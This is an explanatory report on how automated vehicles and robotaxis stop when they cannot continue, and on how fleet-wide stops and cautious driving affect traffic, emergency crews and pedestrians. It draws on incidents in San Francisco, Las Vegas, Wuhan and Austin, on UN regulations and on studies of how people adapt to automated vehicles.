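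NHTSA's *Report 30270-13056*, another Waymo form from the same month, records an allegation that a Waymo contributed to a collision between two SUVs in San Francisco. The Waymo had stopped in its lane with its left indicator on, waiting to move into a turning lane. Human drivers do this too, so it is a much less clear example of odd behaviour.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it brings itself to a stable state, usually a stop. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, a term defined in the standard vocabulary for driving automation published by SAE, an engineering society. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these stops work in practice and where they have gone wrong. The vehicle responds this way when its system determines that it can no longer operate safely within its operational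 design domain, the conditions it was designed to handle. The cause can be a mechanical failure, bad weather that degrades the sensors, or low confidence in what the software has detected or predicted. The vehicle usually slows down, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights.

A vehicle has roughly three options. It can stop in its lane, which is quick and demands little of a failing vehicle, but leaves an obstacle in traffic. It can pull over, if there is room and its sensors can still check the way there. Or it can continue to a better place, such as the next exit, if it still drives well. A more impaired vehicle may have to stop in a worse place. If a car loses all its sensors at speed, stopping in its lane is probably the best it can do.

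The car on US 101 was apparently in good working order but on a road it wasn't permitted to use. Driving such a car another kilometre is about as risky as on any other trip, while leaving it stopped in a lane just past an on-ramp is far riskier. The car stopped where a broken-down car would because it responded to the lack of permission as if it could no longer drive.

The preference for stopping rests on the idea that a vehicle is less likely to hit something if it moves less. Tandon and colleagues point out that this assumes surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. That is usually true on a quiet residential street, where drivers are slow, can see well ahead and have room to wait, but on a freeway each driver has only a few seconds to change lanes at speed. The incidents they collected also include robotaxis that stopped in groups or blocked emergency crews, where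 the harm includes delays as well as collisions.

### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while a human stays ready to take over. It sets out a stopping manoeuvre in unusual detail, though it does not apply to a driverless taxi in California.

The system first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it may begin what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre after at least ten seconds. It may begin the manoeuvre at once if the vehicle or the system fails severely. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. The same principle would require a driverless car to identify the edge of its map before it reached a highway on-ramp, although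 roadworks can still force an unplanned change of route.

During the manoeuvre the car should aim to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s². Harder braking is acceptable for very short periods, for instance to rouse the driver with a jolt, and after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, a stop at 4 m/s² takes nine seconds and 163 m. A driver one second behind who responds after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² never gets closer than about 26 m. The limit therefore protects the vehicle directly behind well, but it doesn't help someone who arrives two minutes later, like the SUV's driver on US 101.

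Drivers who reach the car later depend on its hazard lights and on where it stops. The hazard lights must come on when the manoeuvre starts and stay on after the stop until a person turns them off, though the indicator replaces them during a lane change. The car must stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. The regulation's examples of possible stopping areas range from an emergency lane or hard shoulder to the slowest lane and the car's own lane. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a better spot. Slower systems do not need this ability, so they may have to stop where they are.

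The regulation's drafters in effect accepted a slightly higher risk from another driver's reaction, lasting a few seconds, so that the car would not have to stand in a traffic lane for many minutes. On an ordinary lane change, the car must not force a vehicle approaching in the other lane to brake harder than 3.0 m/s². When it changes lanes in order to stop, it should aim to keep that braking to no more than 3.7 m/s². The gap it must leave also shrinks from one second to half a second if it is moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane.

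Once the car has stopped, it must not move off again without manual input. That makes sense if a driver is in the seat and may have fallen ill, but the same rule would leave an empty robotaxi standing wherever it had stopped until someone came.

Newer rules cover vehicles with no driver to fall back on. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that an official told AFP he expected them to take effect in January 2027. In *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), published by UNECE, which hosts the forum, one of the drafting group's chairs described the drafts as relying more on a manufacturer's safety case (a documented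 argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

The new rules replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which more accurately describes what a stop in a live lane achieves. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment from May, keeps the figure of 4 m/s² in an annex table, alongside the fallback to a mitigated risk condition.

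Where the vehicle should stop is less settled. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed guidance under which a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Waymo would have difficulty arguing that the right-hand lane of US 101 is such a location. But the UNECE working party was still considering a revised version of the guidance document in September 2026.

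In its April comments on the draft, *ADS* (2026), SAE also noted that the text did not require companies to report when a vehicle completed its stop but in an unsafe location, and did not define an unsafe location. If the final text has the same gap, a stop like the one in Miami, where cars swerved and nobody crashed, could go unreported. A regulator would need to count such stops to estimate how often one ends as the stop on US 101 did.

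### The Las Vegas shuttle

A vehicle can stop in a safe place that becomes unsafe while it waits. On 8 November 2017, a small driverless shuttle made by the French company Navya began carrying passengers in downtown Las Vegas. Around noon that day, it came upon a delivery truck reversing into an alley. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019).

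The shuttle detected the truck at 45 m and began slowing at 30 m. It was programmed to stop 3 m from any obstacle in its path, and it did, though the attendant on board also pressed an emergency stop button when it was almost stationary. The truck kept reversing, and its right front tyre struck the shuttle's front corner eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped. Nobody was hurt.

The truck driver had been delivering downtown for at least 15 years. He had seen the shuttle on test runs and knew it was automated. He watched it turn into the street and, he told investigators, assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked left, waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley, and looked right again as he hit the shuttle. Investigators who recreated the scene found that parts of the shuttle would have been visible in his windows and mirrors.

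His expectation was reasonable. Someone driving a minibus towards a reversing truck would probably have hung back, and would have sounded the horn or backed away if the truck kept coming. The shuttle used the same 3 m gap for a long truck turning into an alley as for a parked car. That gap may be ample for a parked car, but the truck needs room for its front end to swing.

The attendant saw the collision coming but could do little about it. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the hand-held controller he needed to drive it manually or sound the horn was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. He and the passengers waved, and he struck the window with his palm. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that the mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also the policy of Keolis, the operating company. Navya's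 control centre in France could watch the shuttle live, but network delay made remote driving unsafe.

The city announced that the shuttle was not at fault and "did what it was supposed to do" (Vanian, 2017, *Self-Driving Bus Crashes on its First Day in Las Vegas*). Police cited the truck driver for improper backing. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, determined that the probable cause was the driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away to let him finish. It also listed a contributing cause: the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. The city's statement may be true, but it is the least useful of the three accounts for preventing another collision. Keolis acted on the contributing cause by telling attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

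Nevada's legal definition of a minimal risk condition, which the board quotes, treats a complete stop as one way of reaching a "reasonable safe state". The definition applies after a driving system fails, but the shuttle's system had not failed; it had stopped for an obstacle. Even so, the stop was reasonably safe for only a few seconds. A vehicle that treats stopping as the end of its task will not respond to new dangers, so it has to keep checking whether the place is still safe, and it needs some way to warn people or leave.

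### When moving is worse

Leaving can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but stopped with her underneath it. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Understanding AI.

The human driver caused the first impact. The dragging was a direct hazard, because the car's own movement created it and the woman could not have avoided it. An engineer worried about US 101 would generally want a stopped car to pull over, as this one did. The manoeuvre went wrong because the car moved without first locating the woman it had just hit.

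A car that stays put after a crash can also injure someone trapped under it. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened with Cruise. If so, they protected people trapped under the body of a car but increased the risk to people trapped under a wheel.

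After a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo cleared its lane more carefully, moving only after a person had found out what had happened. The car hit a child who had run into the road near a school, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child fell, then walked to the kerb. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent in Michigan contacted emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

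Each minute a car waits in the lane for that check adds a crash risk of about 1.7%, given the rate of traffic on US 101 and the same assumed one in 100 chance of a crash per passing vehicle. Moving immediately is better only if it is less likely than that to cause harm of similar severity. When a car has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer see them, the chance that they are underneath is surely much higher, so a minute's wait is worth it. The car on US 101 had hit nobody, so there was no one to look for underneath, and more drivers came off the ramp every minute it stood there.

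## Whole fleets stopping at once, and the people who must work around them

The Waymo in Santa Monica could wait for a remote agent because one was free. That arrangement relies on cars needing help at different times. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo robotaxis were soon driving where the traffic lights were out.

### How the San Francisco fleet came to a stop

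A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns to cross. Sometimes it also sends a request to the company's remote assistance team to confirm that it can go, and waits there until someone answers. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages.

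Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but for several hours the cars crossed without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

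Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo noted that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counted these stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars, which stopped nearly twice each on average. The difference matters for the remedy because a broken-down car needs one tow truck, whereas a car that can drive but lacks permission needs a new response at each junction where it requests one.

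Suspending the service did not clear the streets. San Francisco's emergency services gave their account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Empty cars still had to reach a depot or parking space, which probably meant crossing more dark junctions.

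Tandon and colleagues describe people swerving past robotaxis that had halted in a power cut. This is riskier at a junction where the traffic lights are out than on an ordinary street, because a four-way stop works only if drivers can tell whose turn it is. If a robotaxi arrives first and then doesn't move, the driver on its left may think it is giving way, while the driver behind thinks it has broken down and pulls out round it. Both then enter the junction, perhaps just as the robotaxi gets the answer it was waiting for and sets off.

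Neither Waymo nor the city reported any injury from such a manoeuvre. The city warned that it keeps its records to support emergency work, not to measure the effects of robotaxis. A crash between two human drivers at a dark junction could easily be recorded as a result of the power cut, even if one of them had been steering round a Waymo.

### Ambulances, fire engines and a telephone on hold

The Fire Department's dispatch records show that a Waymo got in the way three times that day. At 2.20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found one blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it so other units could get in. The surge in requests came more than two and a half hours later, so an overloaded queue is unlikely to explain this blockage.

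In the second case, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had been dispatched at 5.14 p.m. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5.28 and called again at 5.55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late, and SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient.

At 5.32 p.m. the city sent firefighters to a building fire near Grant Avenue. It also sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area, and repeated it five minutes later. Even so, a Waymo blocked Grant Avenue completely, with a fire unit stuck behind it. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5.43 and was on hold ten minutes later.

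If a patient got worse while a robotaxi held up an ambulance, that would be a direct hazard, like the robot on the dropped kerb that left a wheelchair user stranded in the road. Secondary hazards come from what crews do to deal with the obstruction. San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and finally take control of the car if nobody can move it remotely. The firefighter who does this has to stand in traffic beside a car that may start moving, and their work at the fire goes undone in the meantime.

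Dispatchers also lost time. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The total is about half of one dispatcher's working time over those five hours. A large control room could normally spare that, but the city received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Most had nothing to do with robotaxis, and waiting on hold left dispatchers less time to handle them.

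Waymo knew of two instances of crews moving cars, while the city counted at least four incidents and believed that staff had left others unrecorded.

### Why simultaneous stops are worse than separate ones

KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. To illustrate, if all 70 were on duty and each request took one minute, they could answer 70 requests a minute.

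If 800 cars each send one request, spread evenly over ten hours, the operators receive between one and two requests a minute and no car waits. If all 800 send their requests at the same moment, the operators have the same amount of work but need more than eleven minutes to get through it. The average car waits about five minutes, and 660 cars wait at least two minutes before anyone looks at their request.

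A queue can also form without a sudden burst. At 60 requests a minute, the 70 operators keep up. At 80, they fall behind by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. If confusion at junctions then makes each request take 90 seconds, the operators can answer only about 47 a minute, so they would fall behind even at 60. In practice the growth eventually slows, because a waiting car doesn't reach another junction and send another request.

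Waymo's figures suggest that the problem was peak demand. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about eleven a minute if spread over the eleven hours to 11 p.m. Even if every crossing had needed a minute of an operator's time, eleven operators would have been enough on average. The queue must have come from a concentrated burst of requests, from requests that took much longer or that cars repeated, or from a shortage of available staff. It is hard to say which without minute-by-minute numbers. Waymo's representatives declined to say at a hearing on 2 March how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transport authority.

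Detours are also less reliable when robotaxis stop together. Suppose an ambulance has two routes to a patient, and a stopped robotaxi blocks each of them 1% of the time. If the stops are independent, both routes are blocked only 0.01% of the time, so the driver can almost always take the other one. If every stop comes from a blackout that affects both routes at once, both are blocked 1% of the time, which is a hundred times as often, even though each route is blocked no more often than before.

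A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking other robotaxis, so someone might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote operators handle each car separately. An operator can tell a car that the junction is clear, but that doesn't help if the Waymo in front is waiting for another operator.

### The Wuhan failure

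Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had a different kind of fleet failure on 31 March 2026. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads. The next morning the police said that the suspected cause was a system failure and that nobody had been injured.

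"System failure" is a vague description of the cause, which was still under investigation when The Express Tribune (2026) carried a Reuters report on 1 April. EVMagz reported that customer service staff blamed network abnormalities, but Baidu had not yet made an official statement on the cause. The number of cars is also less certain than headlines suggest. The official statement referred to numerous vehicles, and the figure of at least 100 came from a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet.

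The evidence for collisions is weaker still. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes videos from the social network Weibo, including one that appeared to show a highway collision caused by the outage. Police said nobody was hurt, which makes a serious crash unlikely but doesn't rule out one that only damaged cars. The clip can't count as a confirmed secondary hazard without a known time and location.

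The passengers' situation is better documented. Police reported that the passengers got out safely. According to GDN Online, the traffic officer said the doors opened but some passengers hesitated to leave because of heavy traffic. Some cars had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with vehicles passing on both sides.

A passenger whose car stops on a fast elevated road could be hit from behind if they stay inside, but would have to cross a lane of fast traffic on foot if they left. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts fastened if a car cannot proceed, though they may leave if they judge it best. That advice is sound at a city junction where traffic is crawling, but less clearly so on an elevated road at night when nobody knows how long the stop will last. If a passenger got out and a driver swerved to miss them, the driver would be reacting to the passenger, who was reacting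 to the stopped car.

More remote operators would have shortened the San Francisco queue, because most of those cars could still drive. Extra operators might not have helped in Wuhan. If the cars there stopped because they had lost their network connection, they had probably lost contact with the operators too. A car needs to be able to reach a minimal risk condition somewhere other than a middle lane, even without a connection.

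*China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investors' website, reports that China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving on 29 April in response. If so, the suspension limits how many cars can stop at once but doesn't change how existing cars behave.

### The blocked ambulance in Austin

Several cars can get in the way together even when nothing has broken down. At 1.58 a.m. on 1 March 2026, people began calling 911 about a shooting at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. The gunman killed three people and injured 15 others. Police officers and paramedics arrived within 57 seconds, according to the City of Austin (2026). About eight minutes after the first call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of nearby Nueces Street and blocked another ambulance.

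Waymo's explanation, reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, is that a rider had hailed the car after the shooting. The car met a blocked road, began a U-turn, and yielded partway through when an ambulance appeared. Stopping for an ambulance is normally correct, but stopping halfway through a U-turn leaves the car across the road. A human driver would probably have completed the turn or backed out of the way.

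The ambulance turned round and took another route. An officer got into the Waymo, spoke to the remote operator and drove the car away. Police told a city council committee that this took a few minutes, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

City officials judged that the blockage had not affected patient care, which is plausible since the first paramedics were already treating people. But that judgement concerns the delay caused directly by the blockage, and people's reactions to the blockage created other risks. An ambulance had to turn in a crowded nightlife district, where a driver in a hurry can miss a pedestrian. An officer who was needed at a shooting sat in an unfamiliar car, talking to its operator, and could not watch the street properly. Both actions were reasonable, and neither is known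 to have hurt anyone.

A second blockage followed minutes later. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and The Austin Chronicle reports that they found four or five Waymos stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances waiting behind them. Firefighters and police officers used hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after someone contacted remote assistance.

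People directing traffic expect drivers to obey a raised hand whatever the light shows. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the committee that automated vehicles comply more with traffic signals than with officers. An officer who steps in front of one and relies on a hand signal to hold it could therefore be in its path when the light turns green. The car is built to stop for people, so the more likely danger is that the officer spends several minutes among moving vehicles trying to direct it, with little effect.

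The same hearing also covered a direct hazard. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water.

Austin already had a procedure for keeping robotaxis away from emergencies. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*, officials email the companies, which should then keep their cars out of a 1,000-foot radius for at least an hour. On 1 March, the exclusion zone took effect late and was much smaller. People near the bar who wanted to go home could still order a car, so their ride requests were bringing robotaxis towards the emergency.

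### Quicker answers and emptier streets

Since the San Francisco blackout, Waymo has mainly changed how it handles its cars' requests to staff. In its filing, it described an alert that warns staff when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they ask less often. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also given hotline staff more training and now sorted problems by priority.

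Having the cars ask for confirmation less often addresses the cause of the queue but removes some human checks. Waymo's cars crossed those 7,000 dark junctions without incident, according to the company. Even if that means no crashes at all, the true rate could still be as high as about one crash in 2,300 crossings, at the usual 95% confidence. Humans also confirmed some of those crossings, so the record is weak evidence about how safely the cars cross without confirmation.

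California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. They must also give crews access to manual override systems, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Local emergency officials can order an area cleared, and a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. A company whose cars violate such an order may have its permit restricted or suspended, California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports.

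Under the first rule, the dispatcher who rang about Grant Avenue at 5.43 p.m. should have been talking to someone before 5.44. But the rule doesn't cover how quickly the car must move. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when crews get through to them. Manual access matters in those cases, though using it takes a firefighter away from the fire.

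The two-minute rule is realistic if traffic is flowing. A car at the centre of a circle with a 1,000-foot (305 m) radius can leave in about a minute at 5 m/s (18 km/h) on a straight street. The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe, queued at a light in front of a line of ambulances, would have struggled to leave in time. The order has to arrive before the cars are boxed in. It could also do harm if it makes a dozen cars turn round at once in front of arriving ambulances, as one car did on Nueces Street. Cars that cannot leave by driving forwards might do better to pull in at the kerb.

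There is still little evidence that these measures work. San Francisco had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers sent messages to avoid an area and then spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor texted it. The Austin blockages happened a month after Waymo told California's regulator about its new alerts, although those alerts were for power cuts and California's rules don't apply in Texas.

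A better test would be an unannounced drill that measures how long the last car takes to leave an area and how long a caller waits while many cars need help. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to join tabletop exercises and, on request, exercises on the road. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to go further and demand proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could knock out traffic lights and phone networks at the same time, so cars would need remote help more often than they did in the San Francisco outage and have no way to request it.

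## Drivers and pedestrians who adapt to cautious vehicles

A robotaxi that blocks a junction catches people unprepared, but people gradually learn to count on one that reliably gives way. A pedestrian may then step out sooner, or a driver may cut in closer, than they would in front of a human driver.

### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this kind of learning with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It treats a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as players in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

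The payoffs below are invented to show how the game works. A short delay subtracts 1 from the payoff of whoever waits. A collision subtracts 1,000 from the pedestrian's payoff and 100 from the payoff for the car's side. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

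A player's best reply is the choice that gives that player the best result, given what the other player does. The pedestrian's best reply is to cross if the car yields and to wait if it keeps going. If neither side chooses at random, the game has two outcomes in which both make their best reply: the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes.

On most streets today, the second outcome prevails. Millard-Ball (2016) explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or not looking. Even if only one driver in 500 fails to stop, a pedestrian who steps out loses 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 on average, while one who waits loses 1. With these payoffs, a pedestrian should wait unless the chance of the car failing to stop is below one in 1,000.

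A car that always yields removes the right-hand column, where the car keeps going. The pedestrian then gets 0 for stepping out and −1 for waiting, so stepping out is always the better choice. In a similar crossing game, *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) found that there was always an equilibrium in which the vehicle kept its speed and the pedestrian waited. That equilibrium is possible only if the vehicle might keep going.

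Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have enough room to brake. A car travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h) and braking at 7 m/s² needs 12 m to stop, even if it responds instantly. If someone steps out 10 m ahead, the car hits them at about 19 km/h. After dozens of safe crossings, a pedestrian may have learned that robotaxis stop, but not how much distance they need.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) measures payoffs in time, so they depend on how far away the car is. The pedestrian's payoff for crossing is the time until the car arrives minus the time needed to cross, and the crossing takes 2.67 seconds in the paper's example. A car that holds 13 m/s covers about 35 m in that time, so a pedestrian who expects it to keep going should want at least that much distance. A pedestrian who expects it to slow down will accept less,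 so a reputation for caution can reduce the safety margin.

There is some evidence that people treat crossings this way. In a version of the game called sequential chicken, which *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) reviews, the two sides approach each other and repeatedly choose whether to slow down or continue. Researchers first fitted this model to laboratory experiments in which they asked pedestrians to play the game. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that it can also explain how people behaved in front of a physical automated vehicle in a controlled experiment. These results support the model of a single encounter, but they don't show that people on real streets grow bolder as they get used to robotaxis, which is the prediction that matters most here.

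### A human driver in the next lane

The better choice changes if there is a second lane in the same direction, with human drivers in it. The robotaxi in the near lane has stopped, but the pedestrian estimates a one in 200 chance that someone in the next lane will fail to stop. Walking straight across then carries an average loss of 5, so waiting is the better choice again, even though the robotaxi is as reliable as before.

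The pedestrian's third choice is to walk as far as the robotaxi's far corner, stop there and look. This takes about a second and removes most of the danger. Pedestrians make a mistake when they treat the robotaxi's stop as permission to cross the whole road.

The stopped robotaxi also hides the pedestrian from the driver in the next lane. Suppose that driver is travelling at 13 m/s and first sees the pedestrian from 20 m away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car travels 19.5 m before the driver brakes.

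It may also be hard to tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes Millard-Ball's caveat that people may wait if they are unsure who is driving. But in the game above, if human drivers fail to stop once in 500 times and automated cars always stop, stepping out in front of an unidentified car becomes the best reply once more than half of all cars are automated. Pedestrians would then also step out in front of human drivers, who are no safer than before. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors, so people can treat them differently from other cars.

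### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Drivers, like pedestrians, can learn to adapt to cautious vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared how closely human drivers cut in front of Waymo's cars and in front of human-driven cars. The study used 25,906 short recordings of traffic made by Waymo's cars. Its software found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of a human-driven car nearby.

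When another car cut in, the median bumper-to-bumper gap was 7.58 m in front of a Waymo and 9.57 m in front of a human driver. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. If one cut-in were picked at random from each group, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time. Among cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 m and 9.25 m, so speed doesn't fully explain the difference.

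The very shortest gaps show the opposite pattern.

| Gap at the moment of cutting in | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

If drivers were pushing in because they knew the Waymo would give way, one would expect more gaps under 5 m, where giving way matters most. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that such gaps don't last because the Waymo reliably slows down. A simpler explanation is that Waymo's cars leave more space ahead of them, so a driver can overtake, move in once comfortably clear of the Waymo, and seldom have to squeeze. The researchers acknowledge that this extra space may explain some of the difference and that their data can't separate its effect from that of drivers' intentions.

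Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 m for the Waymo and 13.21 m for human drivers. Both are larger than the median gaps at entry, which is impossible if the smallest distance is taken over the whole manoeuvre, as the paper defines it. Measuring between the cars' centres would add roughly a car's length and could explain most of the discrepancy, but the paper defines both distances as bumper to bumper.

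The account of speed has a similar problem. The researchers subtract the Waymo's speed from that of the car cutting in and get a median of 6.90 km/h, so the typical car cutting in was faster and was pulling away. Yet they describe this as a higher closing speed. They also write that the Waymo was at least as fast as the other car in 91.4% of cases, which can't be true if the median is right. They could calculate a time to collision, which requires a shrinking gap, in only 61 of the 706 cases, probably because the gap was steady or growing in the rest. At 6.90 km/h, the gap grows by nearly 2 m every second, so a gap of 7.58 m is less dangerous than it sounds.

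The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the 0.5-second minimum that the researchers set for their software. The example they present as representative took 2.5 seconds. Some of the 706 events may not be ordinary lane changes, and checking would require watching a sample of the recordings.

Even taken at face value, the typical cut-in did little harm. The Waymo slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h over the next two seconds, about 0.3 m/s², which a driver behind would hardly notice. Cut-ins are more worrying when the driver then brakes. In the researchers' example, a car cut in 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo and braked, reducing the gap to 5.0 m. At their closing speed at that point, the two cars were 1.1 seconds from a collision. If the Waymo has to brake hard in such a case, it endangers whoever is behind it.

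### Following more closely

Alhuraish and colleagues describe three other studies with similar results. In a field experiment, Soni and colleagues (2022) found that participants accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle and followed it more closely, which the researchers attributed to participants exploiting its defensive driving. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) measured shorter headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) when people followed an automated vehicle than when they followed a human driver. Wen and colleagues (2022) also found shorter headways behind automated cars in Waymo's recordings.

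Soni's experiment is the most useful corroboration because it measured gap acceptance and did not depend on Waymo's recordings. The other two studies concern drivers behind an automated car, who may follow closely simply because it drives smoothly. These studies don't resolve the inconsistencies in the cut-in study, but they make its basic finding, that drivers leave automated cars less room, more believable.

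A shorter headway leaves less protection against hard braking. In the earlier example of two vehicles at 15 m/s, a driver one second behind could cope with braking of up to about 4.8 m/s². At 0.8 seconds behind, the limit falls to 4.2 m/s². Drivers who follow a robotaxi closely because it rarely brakes hard are therefore in the most danger when it does.

### When the display is wrong

An external display that tells pedestrians a car is yielding also gives them something new to trust.

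*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when that trust is misplaced. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 took part in a simulator at the University of Leeds, a 9 m long room where they could walk about with a virtual street shown on the walls. In each of 50 trials, a car came round a corner at 30 mph, and they decided whether to cross its single lane.

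The car had a pulsing white light band. Participants had read in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding, and that without it the car might or might not yield. For the first 36 trials this was true. In trial 37 the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going at the same speed.

The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding, reasoning that nobody does this in real traffic. In trial 37, the car gave the wrong signal, and 19 of the other 53 people were on the road when it passed. This had happened only four times in 636 encounters in the earlier trials where the car didn't yield and showed no light, so the increase was due to the wrong signal.

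The car covered those 38 m in 2.8 seconds, and crossing the lane at a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s takes 3 seconds, so even someone who set off as soon as the light came on had no safe margin. Most participants had stopped at the edge of the road before crossing, and some of those who stepped out noticed that the car wasn't slowing and went back.

Trust fell sharply after the false signal and then largely recovered. When the light was wrong again in trial 50, five of the 53 participants were on the road. All five were from the group for whom the light normally came on a second after the car began to brake, and none were from the group that normally saw it a second before braking. The researchers had expected the reverse. They speculate that the early signal gave people time to learn to wait and check that the car was slowing.

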